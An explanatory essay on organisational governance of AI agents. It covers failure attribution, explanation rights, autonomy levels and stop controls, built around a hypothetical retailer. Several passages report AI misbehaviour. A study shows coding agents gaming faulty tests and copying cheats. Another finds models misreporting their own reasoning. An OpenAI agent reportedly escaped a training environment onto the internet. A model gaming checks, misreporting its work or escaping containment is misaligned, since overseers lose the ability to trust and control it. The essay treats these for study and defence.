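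The retailer's gift card failure fits Perrow's description fairly well. No part broke, the steps followed one another within minutes, and nobody watching only one system would have understood what was happening. The same was true of much of Amazon's outage in October 2025, which involved no language model. Both sets of systems could have been less tightly coupled. If the retailer had made its support agent wait an hour before paying the fiftieth refund for the same product, a person would have had time to ask why so many customers were complaining. But companies usually couple systems tightly because customers like fast service, such as instant refunds.

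The stakes are also very different. Perrow concluded that people shouldn't build complex, tightly coupled systems if an accident would be extremely serious. Losing a few thousand dollars to mistaken refunds isn't that serious, and a shop can accept that some surprises are inevitable as long as each one stays small. His conclusion would apply more strongly to a hospital or a bank running similar software.

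### Many agents on one model

Systems that never exchange a message can still fail at the same time if they depend on the same model. The Pentagon's first 103,000 agents all came from one Google tool. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department then added models from two more suppliers to its platform in August.

An outage is the simplest case, and everyone notices it. A shared blind spot is worse because it is harder to notice. Suppose fraudsters send the retailer 10,000 false claims in a year, and the support agent approves 4% of them. The retailer adds a second agent to check every payment, and this agent also approves 4% of false claims when tested separately. If the two agents' mistakes are unrelated, only 16 claims (0.16%) get past both. If both agents run on the same model and accept the same forged photos, as many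 as 400 get through. Testing each agent separately would give the same results in both cases.

Sharing a model also has advantages. Staff who learn how the model goes wrong can apply that knowledge to every agent that uses it, and a fix from the supplier reaches all of those agents. Whether sharing is better depends on the case, but an agent that checks another agent's work should probably run on a different model.

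### Small departures from the rules

In a 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described the normalisation of deviance, in which people depart slightly from a rule, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes normal, so the next one looks small too. Dulac and colleagues report that at any time the Shuttle had over 3,000 waivers for its more than 4,000 most critical components, which allowed it to fly with possible problems unresolved. They attribute this partly to NASA being unable to wait until it fully understood every part, and not to carelessness alone. Each waiver could be reasonable even as the total became alarming.

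Exceptions to the retailer's storage rule could accumulate in the same way. The marketing team might get one for product photos and then another for catalogues, and a supplier might get a one-week exception that nobody removes. After three years, half the folders might be exempt, but reports on the rule would still show no violations.

Companies may be forming a similar habit with agents. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 38% of respondents said that when an agent goes beyond its permitted scope, the action needs human approval. Another 24% said that it must be logged, and only 11% said that their systems block it automatically. People who see mostly harmless oversteps in a log learn to assume that the next one is harmless too.

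### An experiment on copied cheating

Agents can adopt a rule-breaking practice far faster than an organisation does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on agents that write code. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade any trick to pass the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by writing code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected wrong answer.

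Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison isn't quite fair, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably makes its teammates more likely to cheat too, even if they didn't see the cheat. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record. Showing agents one accepted cheat raised the share that cheated from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, an older model.

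The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, so only 768 of the 32,640 possible pairs were connected. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

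Apart from the agents next to the planted cheat, Vaid did not randomly assign who had a cheating neighbour, so some of the gap between 44% and 2% may have other causes. The planted records are better evidence of cause and effect, but the networks show how far a single cheat can spread through few connections. The number of agents did not explain the cheating, since only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when they had no record to read.

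Checking each submission carefully did not stop agents from copying each other's cheats. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the shared record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 34% of the agents who read them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, limiting cheating in the networks to 12%, compared with 30% without them.

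This is the strongest evidence that a group of agents can have a problem that tests of each agent would miss, but it has clear limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a test that no honest agent could pass, which is rare in ordinary work. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A company that runs all its agents on one model would get that model's behaviour everywhere, whether that is cheating or reporting the faulty test.

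Of 68 agents working alone with nothing to copy, 30 cheated after reading a sentence that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents in teams with an empty record and without that sentence, 4 cheated. This detail applies directly to the retailer, whose coding agent's changes go live when the tests pass.

### Whether agents differ from ordinary software

Large companies already manage many programs and accounts. A company with 200,000 employees has at least 200,000 user accounts, more than the 150,000 agents Gartner forecasts, and nobody reviews how each pair of employees might interact. If companies can manage that, that many agents shouldn't be a new kind of problem.

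National cybersecurity agencies partly agree. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, treats AI security as part of ordinary cybersecurity and recommends strict limits on privileges, strong identity management and continuous monitoring, in line with the security frameworks organisations already use. Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of Token Security, says that "legacy controls don't work" for agents, but his company has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells an alternative. Most existing controls seem to apply to agents at least in part.

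| Existing control | How well it carries over to agents |
|---|---|
| Giving each program its own account and only the permissions it needs | Well, because it limits the damage whatever the model decides to do |
| Closing accounts that nobody uses | Well for agents with their own accounts; badly for those that run under an employee's |
| Listing installed software | Partly, because a short script has no installer |
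| Testing a program before release | Partly, because an agent may behave differently after reading other agents' work |

However, the record with ordinary software is less reassuring than the objection assumes. Canale and Soulis cite a review of 107 studies that concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much unapproved technology their companies use. Companies have tolerated this for decades, mostly because something like a forgotten spreadsheet does nothing until someone opens it.

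Agents seem to differ from software like the storage rule in two ways. They are much easier to create, as the Pentagon's 103,000 in five weeks shows, so a yearly inventory will be out of date within days. An agent's behaviour also depends on what it reads. The storage rule will never start leaving folders open because another rule did, but the agents in Vaid's networks did something very similar. The retailer can therefore rely on last year's test of the storage rule, but it would have to retest the coding agent with the files, messages and past code that the agent now reads at work, including whatever other agents have left there.

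## Explaining an outcome and assigning responsibility for it

Testing the coding agent on the material it reads at work would prevent some failures, but people at the retailer would still have to explain the rest. Someone who asks why something happened may want any of four kinds of explanation. The table gives all four for one refund from the day customers could not open their gift cards.

| What someone may want | What it is | For one $50 refund |
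|---|---|---|
| A record | What happened, in order | The support agent paid $50 at 2:31 p.m., two minutes after the customer wrote in |
| A cause | Something without which the outcome would have been different | The storage rule had closed the folder that held the card's image |
| The system's reason | What in its rules, instructions or processing led to the action | The customer reported a card that didn't open, and the instructions allow refunds for faulty goods |
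| A justification | Why it was right to act this way, or to let the system do so | The retailer would rather pay some false claims than keep honest customers waiting |

The support agent had no information about the folder, so even an accurate account of the agent's reason would leave out the cause. The retailer could have the first three explanations in full and still lack a good justification.

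### One afternoon in four logs

Suppose an engineer had asked the coding agent to make gift cards load faster, and the afternoon went like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:00 | The coding agent moves the card images to a new folder and makes it public, so that browsers can load them directly |
| 2:02 | The images load, the tests pass and the change goes live |
| 2:04 | The storage rule finds no exception for the folder and closes it |
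| 2:09 | Customers keep reloading their cards, and the server loop adds four servers |
| 2:15–5:30 | The support agent pays 140 refunds of $25 or $50, a total of $5,000 |

Each agent leaves an execution trace, a stored record of its inputs, steps, tool calls and results. The rule and the loop leave simpler logs. Read separately, these records can supply only some of the explanations.

| System | Record | Cause of its action | Its reason | Justification |
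|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Edits, commands and test results | The engineer's task | Only what the model wrote | No |
| Storage rule | The folder's name and closing time | The change that made the folder public | Yes, the condition in the rule | No |
| Server loop | Servers added | Higher traffic, but not why it rose | Yes, the calculation | No |
| Support agent | Messages and payments | The complaints, but not why the cards failed | Only what the model wrote | No |

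To find out why the retailer lost $5,000, somebody has to join the records. The folder's name links the coding agent's trace to the rule's log, and the card numbers link the refunds to the missing images. The server loop's log contains neither, so an engineer would have to match it by time and check the web servers' own logs for the reloads. Without those logs, a promotional email sent at 2:05 would seem to explain the traffic equally well. If the clock behind the rule's log was three minutes slow, the folder would also seem to have closed before the tests passed, and the engineer might waste an hour investigating the tests.

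Joined records show the order of events, but finding causes means asking what would have happened if a system had acted differently. The support agent would have paid the same refunds without the extra servers, so the server loop raised the server bill but did not cause the refunds. The cards would have opened if the coding agent had kept the folder private and given each customer a temporary link. They would also have opened if the rule had left the folder public, but then anyone who found an image's address could have spent the card. The rule's action was the most immediate cause of the failure, but it is also the easiest of the four systems' actions to justify.

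No log contains a justification, because people made the relevant decisions earlier. Somebody let the coding agent make folders public, and somebody limited each refund to $100 without limiting the daily total. The retailer can check whether their reasons were good only if they wrote them down at the time. Otherwise, it has to construct a justification afterwards, when everyone involved has an interest in the conclusion.

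### Finding the faulty agent and step

Researchers have tried to automate part of this work, mostly for teams of AI agents that share one log. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) look for the "decisive error" in a failed run. This is the earliest mistaken step that, if replaced with a correct one, would have let the task succeed, assuming the run continued properly from there.

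Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling 184 failed runs this way, or nearly half an hour per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. When the model GPT-4o was given the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases. It was better at finding the exact step when it read the log one step at a time, but was still right in only 14.2% of cases.

The best results on these runs are now much higher. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 52.7%. The method maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the team gave a wrong count at step 19. The method correctly identified step 16 as the mistake.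 Newer models explain some of the improvement, but much of it comes from tracing how information moved, since the older step-by-step method found the right step in only 27.2% of cases with the same model as *DeFA*.

Finding the source of a failure is still difficult in long runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs that averaged 156 steps, with a median of 48 steps after the original error. Its best method found the exact step in 24.1% of cases and the responsible role in 51.1%. Always blaming the role most often at fault in each type of task would have identified the right role in 40.3%. In November, *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) found the exact step about as often, in 23.6% of the same runs, while processing less than half as much text as a model that reads the whole log.

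Some reported scores are much higher. Deng and colleagues' method found the step with the error in 80.3% of 300 runs in which other researchers had deliberately inserted one. However, inserted errors can leave clues that are absent from natural ones. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 such runs by one agent system and found that in 310 of them, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped at the inserted error. Choosing the last step with any recorded reasoning therefore found the error 99.7% of the time, regardless of the reasoning's content. Models trained on these runs scored about as well, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added more reasoning after the error. Models without that training lost at most 9 points. Deng and colleagues also use models that weren't trained on such runs, so their result may hold up, but it is limited evidence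 of how well their method finds natural errors.

People also disagree about which step was at fault. In *LongRCA Bench*, pairs of people labelling the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the time their choices were more than 20 steps apart. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have several defensible causes, because experts have different ideas of what the agents should have done. The paper suggests listing the possible causes, with the reasoning for each, and starting repairs with those that most experts agree on.

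Researchers settle some of these disputes by definition, and different parts of the gift card failure would be at fault under their definitions. The 2025 work uses the earliest decisive error, which here is probably the coding agent's public folder. In *LongRCA Bench*, if an instruction already contains the error and an agent merely carries it out, the instruction is at fault. If the engineer had told the agent to let browsers load the images without a login, the fault would lie in the engineer's instruction. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the point where failure became inevitable. If a later check was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they blame the check, which here could mean the retailer's tests. An automated report that names one culprit relies on one such definition, though its reader may not know this.

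Chen and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the retailer should store what each agent reads as well as what it produces. With logs of only the agents' output, their method found the right step in 17% of cases and the right agent in 54%. Adding what each agent had read, along with details of how the system was built, raised these figures to 30% and 66%. Being able to rerun the system from a suspected step raised accuracy in finding the right step to 33%. A trace that records a $50 refund but not the message and order the agent read is much less useful for diagnosis.

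All this research starts with a run already known to have failed. On the gift card afternoon, each of the four systems would probably have recorded a success. The retailer would have to notice the failure some other way, perhaps from the refund total, and then examine four separate logs, two of them from software with no AI model. The published accuracy figures don't measure how well any method would do in that situation.

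### Records that nobody has in full

A retailer that buys its agents may not get the records it needs. Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index provide detailed traces of actions with the model's reasoning visible. Another six show a summary of the reasoning but not detailed records of tool use. For many enterprise products, public documents don't make clear whether a customer can monitor individual runs, though paying customers may get more than the documents describe.

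HubSpot's Breeze shows why buying better logs might not be enough. Customers create an agent by filling in a template, and HubSpot's software selects one of OpenAI's models to run it. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product of the platform and the customer, neither of which can fully see or control the other's part. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the customer can't inspect how the model behaves. If the retailer ran its support agent there, explaining a strange refund might require the retailer's refund policy, HubSpot's settings and information about the model that only OpenAI has. The retailer could ask the other two companies for help, but it would be wise to agree on the terms of that help before anything goes wrong.

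### Stated reasons and actual reasons

If someone asks the coding agent why it made the folder public, the answer may not give the actual cause. A language model generates that answer in the same way as any other text, from its training and its current input, without looking up a record of the computation that led to the earlier choice. The answer might be that browsers needed direct access to the images, which is a sensible reason and may be true. But the agent may instead have copied the setting from an old page of product photos.

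In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the carry-the-one method taught in school.

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is more useful, but it can be incomplete. In another Anthropic experiment that year, researchers put hints to the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average. Both models are old, and newer ones may give more faithful accounts, but a reader still can't tell from the text alone whether a stated reason is the real one.

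A better test is to change the suspected reason and see whether the action changes. Xu and Gao did this when they added reasoning after the inserted errors. The retailer's engineers could give the agent the same task in two copies of the code, one with the old page of product photos and one without it, and run each, say, 20 times. If the agent made the folder public in 18 runs with the page and 3 without it, the page mattered a great deal, whatever the agent had written. This test needs the original inputs and the same version of the model, which the vendor may have since replaced.

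The storage rule does not have this problem. It closes any public folder that has no exception, so an engineer who reads that condition knows the actual reason for every action the rule has taken.

### Who is responsible for the refunds

Even a complete explanation wouldn't settle who should answer for the $5,000. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands," in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. The retailer has the same problem on a small scale. An engineer set the task and wrote the tests, a security specialist wrote the storage rule, and a support manager chose the refund limit, but none of them intended or approved the outcome.

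Thompson thought individuals could still be responsible. He argued for judging each person by what they did or failed to do, and by whether ignorance or compulsion excused it, rather than automatically blaming whoever is at the top or spreading the blame equally over everyone. If the security specialist knew that the coding agent could create public folders and didn't warn the agent's engineers about the rule, the specialist bears some responsibility. If the specialist had never heard of the agent, the person who should have told them bears more.

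In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. The makers and users of machines that learn can't fully do this, which leaves a "responsibility gap" where no one meets the conditions for blame. This partly fits the coding agent, since no one at the retailer could have predicted that it would choose a public folder that day. It doesn't fit the rule or the loop, whose responses anyone could have worked out in advance. Even with the agent, the retailer only needed to foresee that an agent with permission to publish folders would sometimes publish the wrong one, and it could have withheld that permission. The gap therefore seems fairly small here. It would be larger if the agent had found a way around a restriction that the engineers had good reason to trust.

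In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that blame would fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what she calls a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when the system fails, even if they had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. Her cases include the accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

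At the retailer, this person could easily be the engineer who watches error rates after each release and could have restored the old version by 2:10. Calling the failure human error would be convenient for almost everyone else, but whether it would be fair depends on what the engineer could see and do. If the screen showed thousands of images failing to load and the engineer ignored it for three hours, the engineer deserves some of the blame. If it showed only checkout errors, the engineer had no real chance to step in. The retailer could find out by checking a record of what the screen showed that afternoon, but even companies that carefully store their agents' traces may not think to keep one.

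A common reply to all three is that the organisation deploying the systems remains answerable. The retailer chose them, set their permissions, profits from them and can switch them off, so it owes its customers working gift cards whichever system or employee was at fault. A Canadian tribunal took this view in 2024, after Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay.

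This reply is convincing about who should compensate the customers. It also means a company can't escape its obligations by making its systems more complicated. But it doesn't determine what should happen inside the company. The retailer could write off the $5,000, apologise and change nothing, and the next public folder would cause the same failure. To prevent that, the retailer still needs to ask Thompson's question about each person's part and give someone the authority to change how the coding agent and the storage rule work together.

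### What an affected person can ask for

The law gives some people a right to an explanation, mostly when a decision significantly affects them. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result. According to an Austrian court, the answer was so inadequate that it even suggested the customer was creditworthy.

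In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that the GDPR gives people in this position a right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and to contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, so a complete record, in the terms used here, doesn't satisfy the right. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is an explanation of the cause.

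Companies can't refuse to explain a decision just because the explanation would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that they must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The words "actually applied" could be awkward for a company that uses language models. Suppose the support agent refuses to let a customer pay for a $900 sofa in instalments and writes that the customer's income is too low. The retailer could simply pass that explanation on, but it may not be the real reason. To check, the retailer could run the same application many times with a higher income and everything else unchanged. If the agent still refused nearly every time, its explanation was wrong or at least badly incomplete.

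The GDPR right covers only significant decisions that count as solely automated, so it doesn't apply to a retailer whose clerk genuinely reviews each application. The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask the organisation using a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, even if an employee made the decision based on the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article excludes systems for critical infrastructure and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

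BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Telling a customer that "an AI system assisted our staff" would hardly do that. But neither law's right to an explanation requires the retailer to show that its lending policy is good. The customer learns how the retailer reached the decision and has to argue about its merits separately.

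It isn't entirely clear when people can start using Article 86. According to Cuatrecasas, the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules covers the first three sections of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. However, Article 86 applies only to systems classed as high-risk, and the classification rules are among those postponed. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a Slovenian regulator's summary, gives the December 2027 date for the rules on listed high-risk systems generally. A customer who relied on Article 86 before then could expect a dispute over whether it applied yet.

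Neither right would help the gift card customers, because the failure wasn't a significant decision about any of them. The sofa customer has a stronger claim, and under Article 86 would ask the retailer for the explanation even if another company had built the agent. If the retailer had bought a product that shows only a summary of the model's reasoning, the retailer could owe the customer an explanation that it had no records to support.

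## Setting and changing how much autonomy a system is allowed

A retailer that can't get the records behind an agent's credit decisions could still use the agent to collect each customer's documents and have an employee decide. Governing by degree means choosing how much autonomy to allow each system separately, writing that choice down, and revising it when the system or the evidence changes.

### ExxonMobil's two scales

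In July 2026, Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil published a procedure for setting and changing how much autonomy a system is allowed. It uses two five-level scales. The C levels rank what a system can do, and the A levels rank what the company lets it do.

| Step | Capability (C): what the system can do | Allowed autonomy (A): what it may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when called, such as labels for an image | Carry out single tasks when a person calls it |
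| 2 | Reason well enough to advise people | Give advice, which people act on themselves |
| 3 | Plan and use tools for a task that a person has defined | Carry out a workflow while people supervise |
| 4 | Work out and complete the steps from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with no approval of individual steps |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitoring it and adapting | Run operations within policies that people set beforehand |

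Reviewers first assess capability, which determines the highest level of autonomy the system can have, so a C4 system can get A4 at most. They then ask whether the company can accept the risk at that level, given the possible damage, how easily people could reverse it, and who would answer for it. If not, they consider a lower level. At A1 a person starts every task, and if even that is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system before anyone uses it.

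The largest step is from A3 to A4. At A3, each action must have a person's approval, be reversible, or come with some other way of limiting the damage. At A4, people set the goal and the limits, and the agent may then take even irreversible actions without asking. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

ExxonMobil assesses risk using questionnaires and trained advisers it already used for other AI projects. Other companies would have to use their own risk assessments, so two companies could follow the same procedure and give identical agents different levels of autonomy.

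### An agent held below its capability

The company's system for repairing gaps in drilling data went through this procedure. When someone asks it to find and fix gaps, a supervising agent has one specialised agent locate them, another read the job logs and diagnose the cause, and a third start a repair. Each specialised agent usually takes only three or four steps, because language models are less reliable over longer sequences. The specialised agents are at C3, but the whole system is at C4 because it breaks a goal into tasks and coordinates the work.

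That made A4 possible, but Zheng and colleagues chose A3. A careless repair can corrupt other systems, introduce errors that nobody notices, or waste a lot of computing power. They considered A3 safe enough because staff can check the results against the true data and undo a repair. But undoing a repair doesn't help much if another system has already used the bad data, so a supervisor has to notice the problem quickly.

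The company could also run the system at A2, where it would recommend repairs for people to carry out. Staff could move it between A2 and A3 without reassessing its capability, which would make it much easier to reduce its autonomy temporarily. Zheng and colleagues report no error rates or losses at either level.

### The same procedure for the retailer's coding agent

The retailer's coding agent is probably at C4. Given the goal of making gift cards load faster, it decided on its own to move the images and open the folder. In practice the retailer also runs it at A4, although nobody there has used the term, because any change that passes the tests goes live, even one with effects nobody can undo.

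Suppose the retailer's reviewers now ask whether they can accept that risk. The gift card failure cost $5,000 in refunds, and a faulty change to the payment page could charge thousands of customers twice. They decide on A3. An engineer doesn't have to approve everything at that level, because the retailer can treat different changes differently:

| Change | Arrangement at A3 |
|---|---|
| Wording and layout of product pages | Goes live when the tests pass; engineers can restore the old page |
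| Search results and delivery estimates | Goes live for 5% of customers first, then for everyone if nothing breaks |
| Emails to customers | An engineer approves |
| Payments, gift cards and access to storage folders | An engineer approves |

If six of the agent's 20 weekly tasks fall into the last two rows, an engineer reviews six changes a week. How the changes are sorted matters more than the label "A3", because a retailer could give the same label to an agent that needed approval for every action.

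The storage rule rates C1 at most, so the procedure would not let it act unattended. For both this rule and the server loop, the retailer could skip the capability scale and ask only whether it can accept the risk.

### Controls and the failures they address

A level has no effect until something enforces it. These are the main supporting controls:

| Control | Failure it addresses | For the coding agent |
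|---|---|---|
| Register with a named owner | Nobody knows that the agent exists or who can change its limits | An entry with an engineer's name, the level and a review date |
| Separate identity | Logs can't distinguish the agent's work from an employee's | Its own account, which staff can close |
| Narrow permissions | The agent does something that nobody meant to allow | No access to the settings that make folders public |
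| Limits on spending and scope | Many small permitted actions add up to a large loss | No more than ten releases a day |
| Reversible actions | The damage remains after staff find the error | Old versions kept; new emails held for 15 minutes |
| Monitoring | Nobody notices the problem | An alert when images stop loading |
| Written conditions for changing the level | The level rises out of habit and never falls | A stated number of faultless changes, and a stated number of faults |

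As a test of such controls, the trade body techUK's *Is your organisation ready for agentic AI* asks whether a company can contain an unwanted change, reverse it and control its cost. It also asks whether each answer includes a threshold, a named person and a control that works while the agent is running. For gift card refunds, the retailer could set a threshold of $1,000 a day, name the support manager, and have the harness hold all further refunds until the manager has reviewed them. If customers had claimed at a steady rate on the afternoon of the failure, this limit would have paused refunds shortly before 3 p.m., after about 28 instead of 140.

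*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes enforcing limits like this across a whole company with a single policy program that checks requests from all of its agents. The program can attach conditions to an answer, such as allowing a payment once a manager has approved it. The retailer could then change a rule for all its agents at once, but any mistake in the rule would also affect them all. Raghav and colleagues work for a vendor, SuperAgentX AI.

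Simpler versions are already available commercially. In some of Anthropic's apps, users can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", according to the company's *Trustworthy agents*. For example, a user might always let Claude read their calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation.

### When to raise or lower a level

Zheng and colleagues suggest raising a system's level of autonomy as staff gain confidence and get better at undoing mistakes, and lowering it if conditions change. They don't give thresholds, which are difficult to choose.

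Suppose the retailer will let payment changes go live without approval once it is 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 causes a serious fault. It would need to see about 300 changes in a row without one. A hundred would be too few, because an agent with a fault rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of getting through them all without a fault. Even if all six of the changes that need approval each week involved payments, reaching 300 would take almost a year, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then.

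The retailer can't rely on the agent's record alone to assess the risk of rare, serious faults. It could also run the agent on old payment changes whose faults engineers already know, which would provide several hundred cases in a few days, though they would be less realistic. For product pages, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, it could accept a much shorter record. In either case, it should count every fault that an engineer caught during approval, since those faults would otherwise have gone live.

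Rules for lowering the level involve a different trade-off. The table compares two that the retailer might apply after every 100 changes, for a good agent with a 0.5% fault rate and a bad one with a 3% fault rate.

| The retailer lowers the level after | Chance that it lowers the good agent's level | Chance that it lowers the bad agent's level |
|---|---|---|
| One fault | 39% | 95% |
| Two faults | 9% | 81% |

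The stricter rule makes sense for payments, where one more fault could be expensive, but for product pages it would mostly waste engineers' time. Both rules work only if the retailer still has people available to take over the approvals.

### Stopping an agent

Every arrangement above A1 depends on someone being able to stop the system. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four others had none, even though they can run autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. These products may have a stop button that public documents don't mention, but a buyer would be wise to ask to see it. Some enterprise platforms only let a customer stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. An employee who suspects a problem with one agent may well hesitate to do that at a busy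 time.

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a much faster system for the company's own research, reporting that staff can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of deciding to intervene. The system is also designed to stop the output if the controls themselves fail. Two months earlier, an OpenAI agent had got onto the internet from a closed training environment and run for two and a half hours (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). The two times aren't directly comparable, because the 35 seconds start only when someone has decided to act.

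The difference would matter even in a shop. On the gift card afternoon, the support agent paid a refund about every 84 seconds. If the retailer had decided to stop it, a delay of 35 seconds would have allowed one more refund at most, while a delay of two and a half hours would have allowed about 108, or roughly $3,800. But nobody noticed the problem that afternoon, so better monitoring would have saved more money than a faster off switch.

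Stopping is not always safe either. If the support agent stops, customers wait longer. If the server loop stops during a sale, the shop may go down. If the storage rule stops, the next folder of customer addresses that someone makes public by mistake will stay public. The retailer should decide in advance what each system does when its controls fail. For example, the server loop could keep the current number of servers running and alert an engineer.

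### How an approved level can be wrong

Reviewers can get the initial level wrong. Zheng and colleagues leave measuring how much reviewers' judgements vary to future work. Earlier research on scoring agents from their code gives some reason for concern, since its three raters agreed least about what actions an agent could take. The team that wants the agent will also often describe it to the reviewers. Having a second reviewer rate the agent without seeing the first rating would at least show how much the two disagree.

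The system may also change after approval. A vendor might replace the model or alter a default, or a folder the agent can read might start to hold more sensitive data. techUK points out that a company would notice at once if a new employee started rewriting its messages to customers, and asks whether it would notice an agent doing the same. An expiry date on each approval helps, but with yearly reviews a change could go unexamined for eleven months. The retailer would do better to list the changes that require a new review, such as a new model, tool, permission, data source or connection to another agent.

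A group of agents can also act at a higher level than any of its members. Zheng and colleagues expect this and tell reviewers to rate the combined system, as they did when they found that several C3 agents formed a C4 system. Reviewers can only do this if they know which agents work together, as Zheng and colleagues did. Suppose the retailer's support agent may report errors on product pages directly to the coding agent, which may correct those pages without approval. Each permission looks harmless alone, but together they let customers change prices. If a customer writes that a $64 kettle should cost $6.40, the support agent passes this on and the coding agent changes the price. The customer can then order ten kettles at $6.40 each.

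Rating the two agents together should reveal this problem if someone reports the new connection. It would not have prevented the gift card failure, because nobody had connected those four systems on purpose. Limits that apply regardless of the cause, such as the daily cap on refunds, protect against such accidents better than choosing the autonomy level more carefully.

### Certificates, guidance and law

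A company that sets its own agents' autonomy levels also judges whether the agents stay within them. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" instead. A developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent never acts above a given level on Feng and colleagues' scale of user roles. The certifying body, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would then run its own private tests. If the agent passed, the certificate would state the highest level at which it may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. Other developers and their agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

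Feng and colleagues suggest setting an agent's level by how much help it needs to complete a set of tasks. The agent first works alone, and if it reaches the required success rate, it is at level 5. Otherwise a person, or another AI agent standing in for one, helps a little more in each round, first with approvals and then with advice, until the agent reaches that rate.

This test could underrate a bad agent's autonomy. Suppose an agent pays refunds without asking anyone and gets 30% of them wrong. It would fail the round without help and might pass only if a person approved its payments, so the test would put it at level 4. In use, it would still pay refunds without asking anyone. Testers would also need to record what an agent does when nobody helps it, including whether it stops.

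Certificates would also expire quickly, because Feng and colleagues would require a new one when the agent's tools or environment change, with a faster process for small updates. The retailer's coding agent changes its own environment with every release, so each release could require a new certificate. Staufer and colleagues found outside testing documented for only three of the 30 products in their index.

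Autonomy cases are modelled on safety cases, the structured arguments that industries such as aviation use to show that a system is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. An autonomy case would make a narrower claim, because it concerns only how far an agent acts alone, but making one would still require predicting the agent's behaviour in untested situations.

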